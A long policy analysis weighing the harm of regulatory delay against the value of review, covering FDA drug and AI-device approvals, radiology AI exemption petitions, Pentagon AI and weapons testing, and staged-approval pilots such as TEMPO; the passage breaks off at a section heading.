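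To test whether something other than the law had caused the fall, Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors' services and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and estimated that, without the new law, there would have been about 41 new drugs a year. He therefore attributed the entire fall to the law.

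Losing 25 drugs a year would harm patients only if some of those drugs worked. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing a drug once they learn it is useless, so if the older law had let in many useless drugs, sales of new drugs should have dropped within a few years. On average, sales of new drugs introduced before 1962 hardly changed over four years. He estimated that patients were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs. Based on a pessimistic reading of expert drug evaluations, avoiding ineffective drugs saved $100 million to $150 million, and he thought the true figure was less than half of that. The net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

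The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. If so, the law had mainly removed minor products. Peltzman later objected that the agency's criteria for importance were highly subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, argued that doctors' prescriptions were a poor guide to a drug's value.

Nelson's objection weakens the estimate of benefits more than the count of missing drugs. Peltzman's method works only if doctors learn from experience which drugs are useless, and Seidman thought they generally learn little without large controlled experiments. The 1973 article also left out drug safety, which Peltzman covered elsewhere, so its figures would not include a thalidomide-like disaster that the law prevented.

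Independent evidence supports the finding that the number of new drugs fell. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many between 1966 and 1971. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, examined the individual drugs that British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. His evidence persuaded people whom Peltzman's had not. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau appeared with Wardell before Congress and retracted the agency's earlier denials of a "drug lag".

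Peltzman's figures do not apply directly to software. A new medicine needs years of human trials, whereas most AI devices take the lighter 510(k) route, which should deter fewer products. Small software companies may still abandon a tool because they cannot afford an application, and no official record would show it.

### Faster decisions on medicines

A government can also keep the review and shorten the wait. From 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts made drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that earlier access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000, even assuming that the faster reviews had caused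 every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

That ceiling may be far too low, because it relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Estimates from patient records suggest that the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx took more than 600,000 years of life. An FDA official dismissed the underlying death estimates as a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the harm from Vioxx alone outweighed all the gains from faster review.

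The study is better evidence for giving reviewers enough resources to work quickly than for exempting products from review, because the drugs still had to meet the same legal standard. Likewise, faster review of AI devices would reduce the benefit patients lose while waiting, without necessarily letting more bad tools through.

### A different standard for each disease

The right balance between approving an ineffective product and rejecting an effective one also depends on what happens to patients who go without the product. In a typical drug trial, the standard threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. Researchers usually recruit enough patients to limit an effective drug's chance of failing to 20%. These conventions are much the same for a mild illness and a fatal one.

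Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, proposed setting the approval threshold separately for each disease. They used US data on death and disability to estimate how much each kind of error harms patients' health. They also counted the people who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial and the number of patients the decision would affect later. They then looked for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

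The final version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) found that the best significance threshold for pancreatic cancer drugs was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard one. Patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that may not work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient. The 2015 version gave intermediate thresholds of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

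These studies don't calculate such thresholds for hospital software, but the same reasoning applies. Sepsis is often fatal, but doctors can recognise and treat it without an alarm, so patients can be treated while they wait for better software, unlike people with untreatable cancer. A bad alarm can also draw nurses away from other patients. A lenient standard would be easier to justify for a tool that detected a deadly condition doctors otherwise miss.

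### What device makers and patients gained from testing

Under Europe's older device rules, notified bodies certified only the safety of high-risk devices, while the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, often from large randomised trials. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used this difference to study coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, from 2004 to 2013.

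| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both markets | 10 months earlier | 10 months later |
| Share of stents with a published clinical trial | 20% of those sold only in the EU | 85% of those approved by the FDA |
| Average number of patients in published trials | 280 for stents sold only in the EU | 1,313 for FDA-approved stents |

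European patients had access to far more stents, but their doctors knew less about the devices. Grennan and Town tested whether the missing information mattered by tracking many hospitals' monthly stent purchases. While a stent was in an American trial, European doctors' use of it became steadier and increased on average, which suggests they were learning from the trial. Stents outside such trials showed neither pattern. Doctors apparently learned almost nothing from using stents themselves, probably because nobody systematically linked the stents they implanted to patients' later outcomes.

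The researchers then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would bring patients and companies the greatest total benefit. The best policy required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, and the US requirements were statistically indistinguishable from it. More testing could have raised Europe's total benefit by 3% to 7%. Europe also relied on US testing, and its patients would have been 6.4% worse off if the United States had tested as little as Europe did.

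This result is the strongest evidence here that waiting can do more good than harm, but it concerns one type of high-risk implant. Both regions had safety standards, so Grennan and Town could not estimate what would happen without them. Their finding that doctors learned little from use applies well to sepsis software, whose errors are hard to see in individual patients. Hospitals can learn more easily from using software, though, because they can compare its alerts with patient records if they have the staff. In Grennan and Town's model, if data from use were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the total benefit would rise by 15% to 18%, because patients could have new stents sooner.

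Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the process than the next one. She estimated that this delay cost more than 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval times fell substantially after the FDA published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what the agency required.

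Regulatory uncertainty hurts small companies most. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports Stern's finding that the share of companies short of money was 25% to 52% lower among first entrants than among followers. Her data end in 2007, before most medical AI, but software companies face the same problem. Prenosis had no published special controls to follow when it applied, whereas Bayesian Health did. Clear published requirements can therefore shorten the wait without lowering the standard of evidence.

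### When the FDA relaxed its rules

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared established types of medical device that the FDA had moved into a lower regulatory class with similar types whose rules had not changed. After a move from class III to class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 200%, and serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not increase significantly. After a move from class II to class I, the prices of procedures using the devices fell by a quarter, and reports of harm declined.

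Rogers attributes the decline to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance generally protected makers of class II devices from claims, so ending the review also removed that protection. He found the largest safety improvements among big companies, which cannot escape a claim through bankruptcy as easily as small ones.

This is good evidence that the burdens of review can outweigh its benefits for products with a long safety record. In the break-even rule, such products have a low *p*, so review can prevent little harm. But the FDA chose which devices to release partly because they had caused few problems, and Rogers did not study radically new ones. His explanation is also less reassuring about AI, because patients can generally already sue the maker of a 510(k)-cleared product, so exempting it would add little legal risk for the company. When the FDA later released devices whose makers already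 lacked protection from such lawsuits, Rogers found no notable change in safety.

For Europe, the evidence that slow reviews reduce innovation is weaker. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) notes that until recently this evidence came largely from companies' own reports. It also describes a new economic model in which a long assessment uses up part of a device's patent life. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development for the European market by about 13%. Patent life probably matters less for software that companies replace every few years.

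### How long AI devices wait

Most AI devices face a wait of months. *From “academic success” to “commercial success”*, a 2025 paper on bringing devices to market, gives 6 to 12 months for 510(k) clearance and 12 to 18 months for the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which is meant to speed up important products. Rogers gives an average delay of ten months for 510(k) devices. The De Novo decision on Prenosis's sepsis tool took eleven months. These figures are rough and depend on whether they include the time a company spends answering the FDA's questions.

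With the illustrative numbers above, a ten-month wait raises the lost benefit from 0.45*b* to 0.75*b*, and review breaks even only if a bad tool would otherwise stay in use for about three and a half years. The real loss may be smaller, since hospitals often need months to buy and install software even after the FDA has cleared it.

Clinical trials can take much longer than the FDA's review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that the FDA had given priority because they addressed an unmet medical need. Their main trials lasted a median of three years. Few AI devices need such a trial now, so requiring one for every tool would lengthen the wait far more than a shortage of reviewers does.

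Software also changes more often than a stent. A company may need a new clearance for a major update unless the FDA has agreed to the change in advance. If the company improves its product every year and each clearance takes ten months, hospitals will spend most of each year using a version it has already improved on.

### What AI could add to breast screening

A Swedish trial gives an idea of the benefits at stake. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) in Sweden's national screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that arrangement or screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored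 10.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, in earlier results, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly ever to harm the patient. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore concentrated on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next. Many of these are cancers that screening missed or that grow quickly.

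HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. A difference of about 11 cancers could be due to chance, so it is not firm evidence that AI screening prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports no higher rate of false positives.

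If the 12% fall is real, a programme that screens a million women a year would have about 105 more interval cancers for every six months it went without the software. The saving in radiologists' time is more certain and would help most where radiologists are scarce. AJMC quotes the lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that it might shorten patients' waiting times. The saving would be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

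The software in MASAI was already on sale, so the trial measured the value of a good tool and not the harm from a regulatory delay. It tested one product, version 1.7.0 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, under one country's working arrangements. Critics of review can point to the benefits that women elsewhere are missing. Supporters can answer that health services know about those benefits only because researchers compared the tool with normal care in more than 100,000 women, and that many AI companies have never run such a comparison.

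### The petition to exempt radiology software

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for medical images, asked the FDA to partially exempt such products from 510(k), the agency's premarket review. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025) explains that the law allows exemptions for class II devices if other controls can reasonably assure their safety and effectiveness. The petition covered software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease and software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. A company with one earlier clearance for a relevant type of product could have sold new ones without another clearance. In exchange, it would have had to monitor their performance after sale and meet transparency and training requirements.

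A radiology AI company petitioned the FDA to exempt certain devices, calling existing policy "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argued that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of its diagnostic radiology tasks. The company blamed regulation for this low use and said AI was far more common in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

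The shortage makes delay more harmful to patients, but review is probably not the main reason hospitals use little AI. They already have hundreds of authorised products to choose from. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Price, the difficulty of installing the software and doubts about its usefulness could all play a part, and an exemption would not remove any of them.

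The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would not be limited to small changes, and that a company could use an old clearance to sell an entirely new product with a different design and training data. It added that most imaging models had learned from past data alone and that few had been through prospective trials. In its *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation*, the National Center for Health Research (NCHR) argued that better accuracy does not prove that patients benefit, especially for tools that influence urgent decisions such as how to treat a stroke.

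The FDA rejected the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited variation in how well the devices perform, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It also held that a new review was still necessary even when similar devices had already been cleared. According to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*, the outgoing Trump administration proposed a broader plan in January 2021 to lift 510(k) review from many devices, including AI imaging software, but the Biden administration dropped it after radiologists' groups objected.

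Industry has since pressed for rules better matched to risk. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* that badly calibrated requirements could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It objected in particular to sharp boundaries between risk categories, because companies might design products to fall just inside the lighter category instead of making them safer. The Chamber represents companies that would save money under lighter rules, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

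Rogers found that the FDA had relaxed its rules for established devices without a significant rise in serious injuries. This gives Harrison.ai's petition only limited support, because two AI models that both look for tumours are much less alike than two ventilator tubes of the same type. An earlier model's good record is weak evidence that a new one with different training data is safe, and the new one may be no less likely to be harmful. The petition's other safeguard was monitoring after sale, which could shorten the time that a bad tool stays in use. In the break-even example, an exemption would be the better choice if monitoring removed bad tools within two years. The company would have had to show that hospitals and manufacturers could detect them that quickly, and the FDA was not convinced that they could.

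## What does waiting for review cost armed forces?

A good weapon can become less useful with every week it spends in review, because the enemy can use the time to prepare for it. The break-even rule for medical tools leaves out this loss, since it treats the yearly benefit of a good product as constant. That assumption fits a better sepsis alarm because the disease stays the same while patients wait.

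### The case for speed

Suppose drones attack an infantry company every night because its jammers no longer stop them, and engineers have written an update that should restore the protection. Soldiers die while the update waits for approval. The enemy's engineers do not need approval from an American test office, and they may change the drones again before the review ends. The company would then receive software that was safe and lawful but no longer stopped the drones.

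US officials make a similar argument about whole armed forces. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight but gives no examples. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that commanders will accept the risks of autonomous systems because they will need such systems to survive, and because machines can keep up pressure on an enemy long after human operators tire.

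The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a weapon can lose its value. Both sides fly small explosive drones that a pilot steers through a video link. When jammers blocked the radio signals, makers changed frequencies, and the other side then jammed those too. From 2024, Russian and then Ukrainian units flew growing numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. Other makers added software that keeps a drone on course for its target after the link fails.

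Daniel Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur shell, which steers by satellite signals, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, it hit 6%. US forces had used the shell since 2007, but longer testing before then would not have prevented the drop, because a test measures performance against the countermeasures in use at the time. Ukraine's gunners needed a way to modify the shell and retest it within weeks.

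This is good evidence for fast updates but weaker evidence for skipping tests. RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. An army can tolerate that rate when each drone costs a few hundred dollars and a failure usually wastes only the drone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that American drones also disappointed Ukrainian troops, partly because Russian jamming cut their links. A trial under heavy jamming could have exposed that weakness before the drones reached the front.

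### Hegseth's strategy and the orders that followed

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo in which he told the department to weigh risks as if it were at war. In the memo, issued under the department's new name, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He made the same claim in a speech at SpaceX that month, according to NPR. Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the term, estimate either risk or give evidence for putting speed first.

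In the strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to make new commercial AI models available within 30 days of their public release. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with problems in contracting, hiring and data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. It therefore cannot cancel the operational tests that Congress requires of major weapons, but it seems able to waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, which is the department's own rule.

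Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the department's strategy for rewarding the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is partly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions. But he made speed of deployment a focus of the monthly reports on the department's leading AI projects and set no comparable measure of errors. The Navy's AI strategy repeats his judgement about risk, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

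Trump's June memorandum only partly fits the account in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), which interprets it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, but it also requires testing of AI systems and calls for standard test methods within 120 days. It gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed in early September with the 2023 text still online.

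In a later memo, dated 28 September, Hegseth told reviewers to treat any delay to a counter-drone request as an operational risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth also ordered a single process to cut approval times for software on military networks from months to days or weeks. The process applies only to systems that have already been tested and validated. A counter-drone task force will collect hazard assessments for reviewers to share, which could save time without lowering any standard.

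Hegseth reissued the memo with corrections on 5 November. It tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent. This could correct a tendency to overlook the harm done by delay, since soldiers who would have lived if a weapon had arrived sooner are as hard to identify as patients who die waiting for a device. But reviewers will come to favour approval if they have to explain every refusal but not the approvals that go wrong.

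On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He said Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt, and he plans to "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The leaders of the preparatory team will judge success by how fast a problem in the field gets a working solution, though they add that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026)).

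The command does not exist yet. The team aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation for the full plan, although its leaders wrote on 30 November that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Giving front-line units more say over purchases has a clear advantage, because soldiers have a strong reason to reject a weapon that fails them. But they have less reason to notice one that mistakes farm vehicles for troop trucks, and no one in that arrangement is independent of the people who want the weapon.

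### How much of the delay comes from testing?

The Pentagon is slow to deliver new weapons. In December 2025 GAO reported that the expected time to deliver a first usable capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major weapon programmes. In 2019, shortly before the department rewrote its buying rules to emphasise speed, the average was 10 years across 82 programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the latest average at more than 12 years. GAO expects that figure to rise because several programmes have missed interim steps without changing their delivery dates.

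GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) points out that every month a programme slips, troops rely for longer on older and less capable equipment. Delays to a new refuelling aircraft, for example, have forced the Air Force to keep flying tankers that are 40 or 50 years old. But the averages cover design, funding, manufacturing and much else, so they cannot show how much time the department would save by testing less.

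Weapon programmes often name problems found in testing as a reason for lateness, but much of that delay can come from fixing the faults rather than from the test. Suppose a realistic trial of a target-recognition drone takes four months and reveals that its software confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles, and engineers need another 14 months to correct it. The drone arrives 18 months late, but only four of those months are due to the trial itself. Without the trial, the drone would have arrived on time with the fault, and the engineers would still have needed 14 months to correct it once somebody discovered it in combat.

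GAO says that officials in troubled programmes win funding with optimistic assumptions about cost, schedule and technology, and that tests prove those assumptions wrong years later. A 2011 Pentagon review of 67 delayed programmes supports this account. It found that poor performance revealed by tests had delayed far more of them than problems in conducting the tests had. The testing office had an interest in the result and helped to conduct the review, but so did the office in charge of buying weapons.

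The fast track for buying weapons should take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology, meaning engineers had not yet shown that an essential component worked well enough. Nine programmes that started with several immature technologies have made limited progress on them. Some fast-track programmes have ended without producing anything troops could use. Cutting procedure saved these programmes little time because their engineers were still trying to make the components work.

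Testers also tend to arrive late. GAO compared Pentagon policy with how leading companies work. These companies involve testers when they first plan a product, test in repeated short rounds and ask users for feedback throughout. GAO found most of these practices missing from the rules for major programmes and for the fast track, which together account for most spending on weapons. The rules for software and for urgent purchases were better. A tester who is involved early can find the ambulance fault in a prototype, when correcting it may take a few weeks.

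The comparison with companies has limits, because enemies try to defeat an army's equipment, and an army cannot always release a basic version and improve it later. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in the December report, accepted five in part and rejected one. It also agreed with the 2026 assessment's recommendation that rapid programmes should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

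The larger disagreement is about the remedy. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered less oversight of tests, simpler test requirements and better test facilities, while GAO wanted testers to be more involved and to start earlier. GAO had finished its draft before that order and did not assess it. Simpler requirements could shorten the four months in the example, but they would shorten the 14 months only if they also led engineers to look for the fault sooner.

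### The MRAP

The best-known case of urgent fielding is the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy truck whose V-shaped hull deflects blasts from below. Roadside bombs were killing more US troops in Iraq than any other weapon, and the Humvee most troops used had a flat underside that gave little protection. In February 2005 Marines in western Iraq asked for 1,169 MRAPs. Marine Corps officials set the request aside and relied on Humvees with extra armour. Large orders began only in 2007. That May, Defence Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the department's highest purchasing priority.

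Testing did not cause that two-year wait. Officials had doubted that they needed the vehicle, partly because they did not expect to need it for long. Faster testing would not have saved any lives while the request went unanswered.

Once Gates had decided, the department shortened almost every step. It set few requirements, chose designs that relied on proven technology and signed contracts with nine companies. It ordered thousands of vehicles before testers had finished, so production, testing and delivery overlapped. The checks came later than usual and continued while vehicles were in use. Testers still set off explosives under sample vehicles, and the department stopped buying some designs that performed badly.

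The department eventually bought more than 27,000 MRAPs for over $40 billion. Pentagon officials credited them with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this in Foreign Affairs in 2012. They compared casualties in units that used different vehicles and found that MRAPs protected troops no better than moderately armoured vehicles that cost about a third as much. Defence officials rejected the finding. Such comparisons are difficult because commanders may have sent the safest vehicles down the most dangerous roads.

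Most of the faults that appeared later came from the trucks' weight and shape. The tall trucks rolled over easily, and in June 2008 three US soldiers died in Afghanistan when theirs rolled into a canal. Many MRAPs were too heavy and wide for Afghan tracks, so in 2009 the department ordered a lighter version. Having models from different makers also complicated repairs and training.

Fielding the vehicle early was defensible despite those faults, because troops were dying in the vehicles they would otherwise have used, the technology was mature, and a rollover is obvious to anyone who sees it. Target-recognition software is often immature, and its errors are often hard to notice. A unit may think its drone works perfectly even if the drone mislabels one vehicle in 50, particularly if nobody visits the places it strikes.

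### Does a faster rival make review self-defeating?

The argument from rivalry is that a state that reviews its weapons will lose to one that does not, so careful states will gain neither safety nor victory. A simple calculation shows when this could be true. Let *L* be the number of months before enemy countermeasures make a weapon useless, and *t* the number of months a review takes. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the weapon works without a review, and *q*₁ the higher chance that it works after testers find faults and engineers fix them. The force then expects *q*₀*L* useful months without a review and *q*₁(*L* − *t*) with one. Review is better if *t*/*L* is less than 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁.

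Suppose review and repair raise the chance that a weapon works from 60% to 85%. The limit on the delay is then 1 − 0.60/0.85, or about 29% of the weapon's useful life.

| Months before the enemy adapts | Useful months with no review | With a three-month review | With a two-week review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

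The three-month review is worthwhile for a weapon that lasts two years but does more harm than good for one that lasts six months. A two-week check is worthwhile for anything that lasts longer than about seven weeks, on the optimistic assumption that it finds as many faults as the longer review. The formula does not include the enemy's own testing, so a rival's use of unreliable weapons is no reason to do the same. A fast rival matters because it shortens *L*, and the sensible response is to shorten the review in proportion.

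Supporters of speed can object that the calculation gives every month equal value, although the first weeks of a war may decide its outcome. This objection is weaker in peacetime, when most reviews take place. If the chance of a major war starting in any year is 5%, the chance of one starting during a six-month review is about 2.5%, whereas a hidden fault could stay in the arsenal for decades. The objection is much stronger for a country already under attack, as Ukraine is.

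FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) suggests that the United States could outpace China through faster learning, faster integration and "faster replacement of what does not work". But someone has to find out what does not work before it can be replaced. States have also adopted safeguards without waiting for their rivals. In 1962 the United States began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorised use, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

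The rivalry argument is stronger against checks that protect other people. A commander benefits directly from a test that reveals unreliable software, but a legal review that forbids an otherwise effective weapon near towns protects civilians at some military disadvantage, since an unscrupulous enemy ignores such limits. States accept these limits for moral and legal reasons, even though restraint does not always help them win.

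### What a faulty weapon costs its own side

Weapons that misidentify targets can kill the troops they are supposed to help. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived. Human error and poor communication contribute to many such incidents, so these examples don't show how many testing would prevent.

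Troops may also gain nothing from a rushed weapon. The Army spent eight years and three efforts on augmented-reality headsets meant to show soldiers information in close combat. According to GAO, the programme produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, except for some that the Army may use in tests. A unit that loses confidence in a targeting program may switch it off and may also distrust the corrected version.

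A force's errors can set it back militarily even when they harm only civilians. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro found in a 2012 study of Iraq that insurgent attacks increased after coalition forces killed civilians, possibly because local people became less willing to share information. The result comes from a war against insurgents and may not apply to a battle between two armies.

Speed can also turn an error into a wider war. In a war game reported in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, the speed of autonomous systems contributed to escalation that the players had not intended. One game cannot show how likely such escalation is. But if a machine responds to a false alarm within seconds, leaders on both sides have less time to recognise the mistake before someone retaliates. Oliverio reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the congressional hearing in September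 that AI had cut decision times in the war from hours to minutes.

### Interceptors and attack weapons

The case for speed is strongest for a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles or drones. If it doesn't fire, the missile will soon hit something. The target usually has no one aboard, and its speed and path help to distinguish it from other objects. The weapon normally operates around a known base or ship, where commanders can warn friendly pilots to stay away.

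An offensive autonomous weapon searches for its targets, often in places its designers have never seen, and the vehicles it looks for contain people. A commander who is unsure about the weapon can usually postpone the attack or use a different one. If the weapon strikes across a border by mistake, the other state may think the strike was deliberate. Defensive systems differ in these ways, which partly explains why the Pentagon exempts some of them from its senior review of autonomous weapons.

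Defensive weapons can also kill the wrong people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, whose crew believed they were under attack, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Patriot deaths in 2003 also came from a system built for defence. An interceptor needs realistic tests with friendly and civilian aircraft nearby, even if a base under nightly attack cannot wait for many of them. The base's commander could reasonably use a new interceptor after a two-week trial against drones, but keep similar recognition software out of an attack drone until testers had tried it among ambulances and farm vehicles.

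## Can review be required without holding every system back?

Review can be mandatory without being finished before first use if it is divided into stages. A commander does this by using a new interceptor after a two-week trial but keeping similar software out of attack drones until testers know more. Medical regulators have tried the same approach so that patients do not have to wait for the whole review. A company proves some things before first use, then works under restrictions while it collects further evidence, and can lose its permission if that evidence is bad or never arrives.

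Existing schemes divide the check in different ways.

| Scheme | What the maker shows first | Limits on use | Evidence owed | What ends permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO, an FDA pilot for digital devices | Adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit | One Medicare programme, supervised outpatients, no potential for serious risk | Data on patients' results, interim reports, an application for authorisation | Safety concerns or missed milestones |
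| Utah's acne-prescribing pilot | A plan that the state accepts | A short list of topical treatments | Physicians' reviews, first of every case and later of samples | The state withdraws its agreement or the agreement runs out |
| Change control plan for a device | Normal evidence for the first version, plus a test for each planned change | Only the changes in the plan | Test results for every update | An update that fails its test may not go out |
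| UK AI Airlock | A regulatory question worth testing | Simulated or closely controlled settings | Results shared with the regulator | The project ends, and sale needs normal certification |
| Conditional approval of US animal drugs | Full proof of safety and a reasonable expectation that the drug works | Only the use on the label | Yearly progress, then full proof that the drug works | Approval lapses after a year without renewal, and after five years at most |

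### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA set out its scheme in a December 2025 notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. It covers devices for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, but only within ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays care organisations according to how their patients' health changes. A maker whose device lacks authorisation can ask the FDA for enforcement discretion while these organisations use it. The agency may then choose not to enforce the requirement for premarket review, the rules on experimental devices, and the regulations on informed consent and ethics committees. Outside ACCESS, the maker still needs authorisation to offer the device for the same purpose.

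Companies usually have to do little under enforcement discretion. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA does not expect makers of products under this policy to apply for review or even to register. The FDA asks more of applicants to TEMPO, who submit safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, a plan to reduce risks, performance goals with a statistical plan, and a date for a marketing application. Participants then send interim reports, for example every six months. According to the FDA's question-and-answer page, *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, they should also register their devices and eventually seek authorisation, which the pilot does not guarantee. The agency plans to admit about ten makers in each of four clinical areas, so a mistake in selection would affect a limited number of products.

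The rules for ending permission are less clear. The FDA can narrow or withdraw its discretion if safety concerns arise or a maker misses its milestones, according to *Staying on TEMPO*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. But the agency has not specified in advance how long permission lasts or how much evidence a maker needs at the start. A company with disappointing data would have good reason to ask for more time.

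Patients get some protection in return for the rules the FDA may set aside. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that care organisations must obtain enhanced consent, which means telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive specific data. Medicare can also expel organisations that fail its standards on quality, safety or outcomes, and it will publish their results. Payment by results gives care organisations a reason to drop useless devices, but also to prefer patients who are likely to improve anyway.

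### The first devices in the pilot

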